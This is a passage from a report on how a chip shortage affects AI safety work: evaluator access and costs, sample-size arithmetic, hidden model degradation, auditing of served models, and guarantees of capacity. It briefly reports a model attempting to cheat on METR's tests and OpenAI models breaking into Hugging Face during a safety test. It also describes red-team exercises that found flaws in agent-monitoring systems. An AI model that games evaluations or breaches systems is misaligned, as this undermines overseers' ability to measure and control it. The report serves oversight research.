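| Shortage, budget cut by a quarter, like training | 0.015 | 0.24 |
| Shortage, budget cut by half | 0.01 | 0.16 |

If the developer cuts both budgets by the same proportion, its safety researchers get as much total computing power before the new model is ready as they would have had without the shortage, plus four more months to think. The extra time would help work that depends more on people than on chips. If the developer cuts the safety budget by half, the researchers get a third less computing power by the time the model is ready, despite the delay. Whether the shortage helps or hurts safety work therefore depends largely on which budget shrinks more, and developers don't publish either one in enough detail to tell.

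Delaying the release of a finished model helps safety less than delaying its training. A developer that can't serve a new model to millions of customers can still use it for its own internal agents, which need far fewer chips. Customers would be exposed to the model later, but the developer could already be using it to build the next one. Safety would then depend heavily on how well the developer monitors those agents.

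## What happens to outside evaluators who rent access to models?

Safety teams inside an AI company compete with their colleagues for chips. Outside evaluators need tokens from the company whose model they are testing, and that company decides how many they get, for how long and on what terms. An evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually consists of many repeated runs, so a limit on tokens limits how much evaluators can find out.

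### Who tests, and how they get access

University researchers mostly use the same API as other customers, with the same prices and rate limits. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run programmes that give researchers free credits. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 at a time. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) at about $800, so a $1,000 grant would pay for testing one agent once.

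METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, gets much more. It takes no funding from AI companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and what METR calls "significant free tokens". METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several developers leave this access open to METR for research even when it isn't evaluating a particular model.

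METR also tests some models before release. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final GPT-5.6 Sol model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safety filters (METR, 2026). METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report.

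Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, also tests models before release. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do the same under voluntary agreements with developers.

The closest access depends more on the developer's trust than on how many tokens the evaluator can use. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's system for monitoring its own agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

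### What an evaluation costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent tests with 9 models on 9 benchmarks. The tests cost about $40,000 in total, or about $1.84 each. Their logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per test.

Costs vary widely around that average. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for running one agent through a whole benchmark once. A single run is often not enough, because agents are unreliable. On one customer service benchmark, an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single run, but it succeeded in all eight runs on only 25% of tasks. The last column of the table therefore gives the price of eight runs.

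| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | One pass | Eight passes at the highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 | $12,800 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need web searches and other tools | $8–$2,829 | $22,600 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | $44,000 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers | about $9,500 | $76,000 |

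Eight passes would raise the cost of the whole leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000. A developer improving an agent also has to retest it after each change. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through another coding benchmark can cost over $2,200, and that a development cycle may need dozens of passes.

Some of this spending is avoidable. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. Published prices aren't a perfect guide to such savings. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) shows, using records from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, that inconsistent accounting can distort comparisons. Evaluators also often have to try both the expensive and the cheap set-up to find out the most a dangerous model can do.

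Evaluations that involve training a model also need rented chips, so they get more expensive when rents rise. One pass through RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, takes 56 to 336 H100-hours. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes a rent of $2.50 an hour, which puts the longest pass at $840. The same pass would cost about $1,100 at September's rent of $3.28.

Tests also have to get harder as models improve. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. At that rate, a test has to become about ten times longer each year to stay equally hard. If token use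 grows in proportion, a run that uses 500,000 tokens today will have to be replaced in a year by one that uses 5 million.

### How much a smaller test can miss

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent does something dangerous, such as deleting a user's files without permission. If it does so in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The borderline rate is

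$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Seeing no failures in 3,000 runs rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000. Suppose, using invented figures, that each run uses 500,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10. The test then uses 1.5 billion tokens and costs $15,000. It takes 12.5 hours at a rate limit of 2 million tokens a minute, but 125 hours at a limit of 200,000, which is longer than a five-day testing window.

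The five-hour shortfall hardly matters, because the evaluator could stop after 2,880 runs and still rule out a rate above about 1 in 960. But this test would take up the entire window, leaving no time to run other tests or to repeat this one after a software fault. A two-day window would fit only 1,152 runs, enough to rule out only rates above about 1 in 385.

Even 3,000 runs without a failure are limited evidence for a model with many users. A model that fails on average once in 2,000 runs has a 22% chance of passing that test. If customers then ran it a million times a day, it would fail about 500 times daily.

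For common outcomes, evaluators usually report a success rate with a margin of error, calculated in the same way as for Meta's moderation models. It shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting a test from 200 runs to 50 doubles it. The same cut does more damage to a search for rare failures, because the highest rate that a clean test leaves open roughly quadruples:

| Runs | Margin of error if the model succeeds half the time | Highest failure rate left open if no run fails |
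|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 percentage points | 5.8% |
| 200 | ±7 percentage points | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | ±1.8 percentage points | 0.1% |

This arithmetic assumes that every run is independent, which is reasonable if each one uses a different task. Repeating the same tasks adds less information. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would succeed in all eight runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. The customer service agent did so on 25%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. If half of the variation in results comes from these differences between tasks, running 50 tasks four times each gives a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with 7 for 200 different tasks.

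More tokens are a poor substitute for more tasks. METR ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports much tighter estimates for recent models as a result.

New tasks are also expensive to create. METR has skilled people do each task to see how long it takes. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two such attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. One flaw would cost at least three times as much as all the tokens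 in the 3,000-run example.

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows another problem that a larger token budget can't solve. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% range: 5 to 40 hours) when it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. More runs would have narrowed the first range, but wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating.

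### Days instead of weeks

Some evaluators said they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often shared a single rate-limited API endpoint with other testers. They quickly reached its usage caps and couldn't run large or thorough evaluations before the release.

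In the invented example, four testers who shared 2 million tokens a minute equally would each need 50 hours for the 3,000-run test instead of 12.5. Using more computers wouldn't shorten that time. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by running it on hundreds of virtual machines at once, but this works only if the API accepts requests as fast as the machines send them.

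Axios doesn't name the developers or count the testers, so it's hard to tell how widespread the problem is. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quotes a company report saying that in 2024 Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn down or switch off its safety filters. That is consistent with testers getting less time since then, but it covers only one company and one model.

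A chip shortage probably explains only a small part of these limits. The 3,000-run test uses as many tokens as OpenAI's API handled in about six seconds at the end of March 2026. A hundred evaluators, each with 200,000 tokens a minute, would have added about 0.1% to that traffic. An unreleased model may run on only a few machines until its launch, so the testers' share of those machines could be much larger. But the developer decides how many machines to use, and adding a few more would cost it little.

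Competition explains the short testing windows better than the compute shortage does, since a finished model earns nothing from customers while it waits for testers. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that short windows and limited API access are both "downstream" of a more basic problem, which is that developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". If Chan is right, that problem would remain after the shortage ends.

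Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks the period just before release is the wrong time to concentrate on, because a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal testing. As a recent example, Axios cites an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety test. Testing earlier would ease the rush before a launch, but developers would have to give outsiders access to unfinished models, which they are most secretive about.

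### Access lost for other reasons

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to develop competing products. OpenAI replied that it had used the access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements.

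When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, it said it would still allow access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude Code that August, so it may well have been short of chips, but it gave a commercial reason for the cutoff.

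The exception is hard to apply. OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, and on how they respond to prompts about child sexual abuse, self-harm and defamation. Such a comparison can show OpenAI where its own model is less safe, but it can also help OpenAI build a better competitor to Claude, and Anthropic decides how to classify it. Independent evaluators have less to fear from this rule because they don't sell a rival model.

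Governments can also restrict access. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it said the US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it planned a general release within weeks. METR published its evaluation the same day because it already had special access, but a university group with only an ordinary API account had to wait.

Evaluators sometimes see evidence they can't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions, which had nothing to do with chips, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

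Developers also retire old models, which prevents outside researchers from repeating studies that used them. Retirement also makes it harder to tell whether a dangerous behaviour is new. After METR added 58 tasks to its tests, it could run earlier models on those tasks only if the models were still available somewhere. In March 2023, OpenAI gave about three days' notice that it would end access to an older coding model, also called Codex, which many academic papers had used. When researchers complained, OpenAI let them keep using the model through its research access programme.

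Developers retire models partly to free up capacity, because models with few users are very inefficient to serve. In the rack example from the beginning, a rack with one user produces less than 0.2% of the tokens it could produce with full batches. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. Evaluators could therefore test these models again later, but only if someone loads them back onto chips and gives the evaluators access.

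### Will cheaper tokens solve the problem?

The price of a fixed level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses this kind of fall to answer the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that newer training methods create a lasting burden of inference costs because they mainly help models make good use of longer outputs.

Both arguments are partly right for evaluators. Testing for abilities that models already had last year gets cheap quickly. But most safety evaluators need to test the newest model, at today's price, on tasks long enough to be difficult for it. If the newest model's price per token is the same next year and each run needs ten times as many tokens, the $15,000 test will cost $150,000. Lower prices also don't raise rate limits or lengthen testing windows.

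Evaluators can save tokens by running fewer or shorter tests. On older benchmarks, where a model gives one answer to each question, researchers have cut computing 100- to 200-fold and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best comparable method cuts it only 2- to 3.5-fold, by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. *EarlyEval* predicts how a run will end and stops it early, which saves many steps while preserving success rates and rankings.

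These methods work well for ranking agents, but they may miss rare failures. A run that seems certain to succeed after ten steps may still go wrong at the fortieth, and an evaluator who stopped it early won't know. Tasks that nearly every earlier agent handled well are also worth keeping in a safety test, because a failure on one may be the first sign of a new problem.

### Open models and free credits

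An evaluator can download an open-weight model and run it without a developer's rate limits, and the developer can't take back or retire that copy. But the evaluator still needs chips. At the highest throughput SemiAnalysis measured for a 72-chip rack, 1.5 billion tokens would take about 26 minutes. If agents' long requests cut that throughput to a tenth, the 3,000-run test would take about 4.4 hours and cost roughly $2,900 at late November's rent for a B200, a fifth of the invented API price. During a shortage, though, suppliers have little reason to rent out a whole rack for an afternoon. With a one-day minimum rental, the test would cost about $15,700.

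Open models are very useful for developing tests and for studying why a behaviour occurs. But testing them can't replace testing closed models, because the best open-weight models are some months behind, and finding no problems in Kimi is weak evidence about what Claude or GPT would do.

Free credits give evaluators access to closed models and cost developers less than their list price. Going by Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, tokens that sell for $15,000 cost about $2,200 to serve. But during a shortage, when all the chips are busy, a developer that gives those tokens away may lose the full $15,000 in sales.

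Evaluators can also lose credits to theft. In March 2026 someone stole one of METR's API keys for public models and used a substantial amount of its credits, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. METR said the consequences were limited.

Credits also make the evaluator depend on the company it is judging. Barnes lists free access among METR's "conflicting incentives". METR still uses the free tokens, but it has since reduced another of these incentives. Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, within limits, but it now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

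There's little sign that free tokens have made METR's published work too lenient. It has reported vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it judged Anthropic's safeguards weaker than the public evidence suggested. But outsiders can't see which criticisms an evaluator decided not to make, or which evaluators never got access. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that OpenAI's review hadn't changed the report's conclusions. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

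Donors can pay for tokens instead. Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant for its compute budget in July 2026, according to its *Support us*. That would cover 40 tests like the one in the example. The grant doesn't remove every financial tie to AI developers, since Epoch AI has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could easily afford the $15,000 test. Barnes named hiring as its main constraint. An ordinary API account also doesn't include unreleased models, their raw reasoning or a company's internal records. Cost is a bigger problem for many university groups, which can do useful work with public models but would have to pay $76,000 for a reliable test of a single agent on PaperBench.

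## Does a shortage change the model that customers and evaluators get?

Customers and evaluators who get enough tokens may still not get the model they expect. A developer can save computing power by changing how it serves a model without changing the model's name or price. Anthropic has admitted lowering the default effort in Claude Code, though it says it did so for speed. There's no proof that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has secretly served a worse model because it was short of chips, but outside testers could easily miss it.

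### Ways to save without announcing a limit

Most recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports that high effort often takes several times as many tokens as low effort. On easy questions the extra tokens make little difference. On one hard counting puzzle, Claude Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer at low effort after about 11,000 tokens and the right one at high effort after about 22,000. Customers would have trouble noticing a cut in reasoning, because most large developers charge for all of it but show at most a summary (*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, 2025).

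A developer can also quantize the model, which means storing each of its weights in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights take up and the time it takes to read them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared open models with their 8-bit versions. Llama-3-70B's score on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 78.2% to 77.8%. The much smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a maths test, though each of those scores is an average of only four runs.

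Sending some requests to a smaller model can save more. Llama-3.1-70B needs about a sixth as much arithmetic per token as Llama-3.1-405B. It may do just as well on simple requests, so how much quality drops depends on how well the developer picks out the hard ones.

Shortening the context also saves a lot of capacity, since long inputs use so much, but the model can't follow instructions in the part that was cut. Finally, the developer can edit the system prompt, the instructions it puts before the user's message, to ask for shorter answers. That saves output tokens, but a model that writes less while it works may make more mistakes.

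These changes affect a developer's income differently. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so lowering the model's effort cuts the developer's costs without reducing what subscribers pay. API customers pay less when the model writes less, but a developer with more demand than its chips can serve can sell the freed capacity to someone else. Lowering precision or substituting a smaller model leaves the API customer's bill unchanged, so a dishonest provider gains most from hiding those changes.

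### What Anthropic found behind the complaints

In August 2025, developers shared many examples of Claude writing worse code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Willison (2025) notes that some accused Anthropic of deliberately making Claude worse to save money. Anthropic denied this in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), when it had found only two of the three bugs it later identified. In its full account of the bugs, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, it wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

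Users complained about quality again in the spring of 2026, during the shortage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes Anthropic had made to its own products.

| Period | What changed | Deliberate or a bug? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5 to September 2025 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Bug | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
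| August 25 to September 2, 2025 | A faulty setting on servers with Google's chips | Bug | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| Late August to September 12, 2025 | New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler fault | Bug | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out |
| March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Default effort in Claude Code went from high to medium | Deliberate | Users found it less intelligent |
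| March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Claude Code deleted old reasoning after an idle hour, then kept deleting it on every turn | Deliberate change with a bug | Forgetful, repetitive work |
| April 16 to 20, 2026 | The system prompt asked for very short messages | Deliberate, but the harm was unexpected | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

All three bugs of 2025 had some connection to using chips efficiently. A routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the first one much worse, and the other two came from shortcuts meant to choose tokens faster. A company short of chips has reason to do more such work, so a shortage could cause more of these bugs even if nobody intends to lower quality.

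The change in default effort from high to medium is the best candidate for a hidden saving, though it was only partly hidden. Claude Code showed users a message about it and let them switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic said that high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen, and that medium effort helped users stay within their limits. A wish to save computing power may also have played a part, since the change came a few weeks before Anthropic tightened those limits at peak hours, but Anthropic doesn't give that as a reason.

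The caching bug is poor evidence of a secret effort to save computing power, because it caused cache misses that used more of it. Anthropic thinks these misses also explain why some users' limits ran down unusually fast.

Both accounts come from Anthropic, the company under suspicion, though they include dates and embarrassing details that it could have left out. In the 2026 account, Anthropic says that it never "intentionally" degrades its models and that the problems didn't affect the API. A developer can truthfully make these claims about its model even if it has set its own product to make the model think less.

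Anthropic's usual evaluations initially missed the problems in both years. Small drops in performance are hard to measure. If a model's success rate falls from 50% to 47%, a tester needs about 2,100 independent runs before the change and 2,100 after it to bring the margin of error on the difference down to three points, which is still as large as the drop itself.

### Comparable cases at OpenAI and Google

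On July 29, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had changed GPT-5.6 Sol after release. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 everyday tasks on leading models once a day, and its results from a nine-day trial that month suggested that the model had become worse within days. The decline is less certain than the change, because ordinary daily variation in a second trial in August was large enough to reorder the top three models. The paper does not connect the change to a shortage of chips.

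An older, much-cited case is weaker evidence of hidden changes. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% that June, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different.

The evidence of such a change at Google is weak. Zhang, Zhang and Liu tested Gemini 3 Flash on four dates about two weeks apart, and its accuracy at low effort varied between 71% and 87%. Each test seems to have used only a few dozen questions, so chance could explain much of the difference.

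### How outsiders can test a served model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early statistical test of whether an API serves the model it names. The tester runs the published weights of an open model, sends the same prompts to the API, and compares the two sets of answers. A single answer proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt in many ways. The test therefore counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. Let *M* be the average number of matches between two answers to the same prompt. The distance between the two sets is

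$$D = M_{\text{reference}} + M_{\text{API}} - 2M_{\text{mixed}}$$

where the last term pairs one answer from each set. In an invented example, two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two API answers, but a mixed pair matches at only 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, *D* would be close to zero. To see whether 6 could be chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and counts how often *D* comes out as large.

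The test detected quantized or watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. A few were as far from the real model as a different model would be. An endpoint that differs isn't always worse, though, and the distance correlated only moderately with accuracy on coding problems.

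The test also has two weaknesses that a provider could exploit. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit version of the model. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send just those to the real model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial substitution. Honest providers also change a model's answers, for example through default prompts or the amount of randomness they allow. These choices shift all the answers, whereas a substitute model produces a few that would be very unusual for the real one. The method corrects for the common shift and then counts the unusual answers. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. With the same allowance for honest variation, Gao's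 test and the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected the substitute on short answers. But in one set-up *API-TAIL* never detected the previous release of the same model, which is an obvious substitute.

Other methods look for changes over time without needing the weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the next token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) used prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change to the model changes which one it outputs. Eight of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together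 AI that it had redirected a model's name to a different model.

These studies provide little evidence on whether the leading models get worse at peak hours. The first method needs token probabilities, which Anthropic's API didn't provide as of March 2025, and the second study left out expensive endpoints. The hourly study also compared each full day with the next, so it would have missed a dip that recurred every afternoon. Its failure to detect changes in OpenAI's models is therefore good evidence against lasting changes to the models it tested, but not against daily ones. It is still unconfirmed that developers lower quality when they are busy, but outsiders could test this by comparing answers from 10 a.m. and 10 p.m.

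A provider can reduce reasoning effort without changing the model, so detecting this needs its own test. Zhang, Zhang and Liu send each puzzle twice, once at the effort the customer paid for and once at a lower one. If the provider secretly uses low effort for both, either answer is equally likely to be better, and the chance that the paid effort wins seven times in a row is only (1/2)<sup>7</sup>, or 0.8%. They tested seven relays, which are companies that pass customers' requests on to developers, and six failed for at least one model. In 9 of the 20 failures the relay seemed to deliver too little reasoning, and in 11 too much, which can raise the customer's bill. Overcharging explains those 11 better than a shortage of chips does. The test couldn't check GPT-6 Astra, whose low effort did as well as high effort on the puzzles, or Claude Fable 5.2, for which an audit would have cost over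 $10.

Stronger checks need the provider's cooperation. *DiFR* (2025) can detect a wrong set-up using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens if the provider shares the random seed it used. Secure hardware can certify which model is running, and Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a busy server's throughput by less than 3%.

### When the tested model isn't the one people use

A safety result applies to a model at the effort level, with the system prompt, and on the date it was tested. From March 4 to April 7, 2026, an evaluator using Claude Opus 4.6 through the API at high effort would have tested a setting that most Claude Code users didn't have. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, about a month before OpenAI reported changing the model, so METR's results may not fully apply to the later version.

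Such a difference can make the model riskier than the test suggested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent wrongly deletes files in 1 of 3,000 runs at high effort, where it usually checks for a backup first. At low effort it skips many of these checks and fails in 1 of 300. If the developer uses low effort for a tenth of all runs, at the busiest hours, the overall rate is

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{3000} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{300} \approx \frac{1}{1600}$$

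which is nearly twice what the evaluator measured.

Lower effort can also reduce risk. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks at high effort and 15% at low effort. If it is tested at high effort but runs at low effort during peak hours, criminals who use it at those hours get less help than you would expect from the test. The reduction in risk is small, though, if they can select high effort themselves or wait until night. Tests for dangerous abilities should therefore use the highest effort anyone can get, while tests for accidents should also cover the lowest effort customers receive.

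Evaluators may also get the weaker model. If a fifth of the runs in the hacking test went to a substitute that couldn't do any of the tasks, the measured success rate would be 24% instead of 30%. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme version of this problem among unofficial resellers, which researchers use because official access is expensive or blocked in their country. The paper identified 17 such services in 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. Some resold models scored lower for harmful answers than the official ones, and others scored nearly twice as high. The lower scores would make the official model look safer than it is.

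## What would keep safety work running through a shortage?

Most safety work needs so few tokens that a supplier could protect it with a small share of its capacity, even when all its chips are in use. Outside evaluations barely add to a large developer's traffic. Moderating a very large platform takes more. The invented example with 100 million flagged posts a day would need about 140 million tokens a minute, or 0.6% of what Google's Gemini APIs were processing. The harder problems are deciding what counts as safety work and giving suppliers a reason to keep their promises.

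### Guarantees in the contract

A customer can ask its supplier to guarantee a minimum rate of tokens, even during a shortage. Cloud companies already sell something similar as reserved capacity, but no developer appears to have published a guarantee specifically for safety work.

Reserved capacity suits moderation, which runs all day, much better than it suits evaluators. An evaluator who runs the earlier 3,000-run test four times a month, at 2 million tokens a minute, needs the capacity for 50 of the month's 730 hours. At $10 per million tokens, reserving it for the whole month would cost $876,000, compared with $60,000 for the tokens used. Ten such evaluators could share one reservation for $87,600 each, though they would probably all want it in the week before a big release. The supplier could guarantee capacity more cheaply by lending it to other customers and taking it back whenever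 an evaluator needs it. The guarantee would then cost the supplier little more than the tokens evaluators use.

The penalty for breaking the guarantee also has to be large enough to deter the supplier. Cloud companies usually compensate customers for poor service with a credit worth part of the bill. Suppose a platform pays $100 for tokens that another customer would buy for $150. If the supplier breaks its promise, it gives up the $100 and pays a $25 credit but earns $150, so it comes out $25 ahead. The penalty would have to exceed $50, the difference between the market price and the contract price. That difference grows as a shortage gets worse, so a fixed credit protects the customer less.

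Notice before a cut gives the customer time to prepare. Suppose the platform in the moderation example loses 40% of its capacity and needs 60 days to get a fallback model ready. Until the fallback is running, the platform leaves the lowest-risk posts unchecked and misses 90,000 more harmful posts a day than before the cut. Once it is running, that number falls to 20,000. With 30 days' notice, the delay in starting the fallback adds 2.1 million missed posts, and with 60 days' notice there is no delay. SpaceX gives its tenants 90 days' notice, but it rents out whole clusters. A supplier of tokens may not know 60 days ahead that demand will surge, so to guarantee that much notice it would have to keep spare capacity and charge for it.

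### Why a priority label needs a gatekeeper

A supplier could instead let customers label requests as safety work and serve those first. This costs nothing while there is capacity to spare, but it fails if everyone can use the label. Suppose customers want 125 units of computing, of which 5 are for safety work, and the chips can supply 100:

| Units labelled as safety work | Labelled requests served | Other requests served |
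|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 79% |
| 50 | 100% | 67% |
| 90 | 100% | 29% |
| 125 | 80% | None left to serve |

Each customer who misuses the label makes service worse for those who don't, which gives them more reason to misuse it too. In the end the supplier serves 80% of safety work, the same share it would serve without the label.

The supplier can stop customers from using safety priority for large amounts of ordinary work by approving particular organisations and capping each one's priority use. An approved customer that uses its allowance on ordinary work has less left for safety work. But if the developer chooses who qualifies, evaluators have one more reason to stay on good terms with it. A government institute could keep the list instead, although new and small groups might have trouble getting onto it.

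### Keeping a second model ready

A contract with a second supplier helps if the two run short at different times. Suppose each limits its customers on 10% of days. If these days were independent, both would limit customers on only 1% of days. But in a general shortage, customers leave one supplier for the other and overload it too. If the second supplier limits customers on 60% of the days when the first one does, both do so on 6% of days.

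An in-house or open-weight model avoids this problem as long as the customer has chips to run it. Meta took this route when it moved moderation from Gemini to its own Muse Spark. The chips may cost less than expected. In the moderation example, the 40% of posts above the cap need 80 billion tokens a day, or about 930,000 per second. One rack of 72 chips could handle that with a trillion-weight open model at the highest throughput SemiAnalysis measured, and would cost about $480,000 a month at late November's rent for a B200. Traffic peaks might double or triple the cost, which a company of Meta's size could still afford.

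Keeping the fallback accurate takes continuous work because slang, scams and the platform's rules change. The platform can run the fallback alongside the main model on 1% of flagged posts and have people label a sample of the posts where the results differ. It should also let the fallback make some real decisions each week, because a test on copied traffic won't reveal every fault in the surrounding software.

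A developer can use a smaller model as a backup for monitoring its own agents. If that is overloaded too, the developer can pause the agents until a monitor is available. A shortage of monitoring would then slow the developer's own work, so the developer would have a strong reason to provide enough chips for monitoring. However, a faulty monitor could stop all of a company's agents, so developers might pause only those with access to sensitive systems.

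### Deciding what to drop first

When electricity runs short, grid operators follow a written plan that cuts off some districts and keeps hospitals supplied. A platform can rank its checks in the same way, by how much harm each prevents per unit of computing. In this invented example, harm is in arbitrary points:

| Check | Computing units | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
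| Threats and child abuse | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Scams | 20 | 300 | 15 |
| Harassment | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Second look at removals | 15 | 60 | 4 |
| Spam | 25 | 50 | 2 |

If the platform loses 40 of its 100 units, it can keep the first three checks and prevent 90% of the harm. If it instead cut every check by 40%, it would prevent only 60%, assuming the harm prevented falls in proportion.

Such a plan takes very little effort to write, but the scores are judgements that people will disagree about. For example, dropping the second review of removed posts mostly hurts users whose harmless posts disappear. Spammers would also exploit the missing check once they noticed it, so the platform should keep checking a small random sample in every category.

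Evaluators can plan similarly by first running a few tests of every risk, then spending the remaining tokens on the most worrying results. They can also write down in advance the minimum number of runs they will require before drawing a conclusion. Otherwise a test that ran out of tokens may look like one that found nothing.

### What the EU's code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, contains the clearest published duty to provide computing power for evaluation. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise their evaluation teams "adequate compute budgets, including to allow for sufficiently long model evaluation runs". These budgets must also allow for parallel and repeated runs. Where suitable, the teams also get access to a model's raw reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20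 business days as an example of enough evaluation time for most risks and methods.

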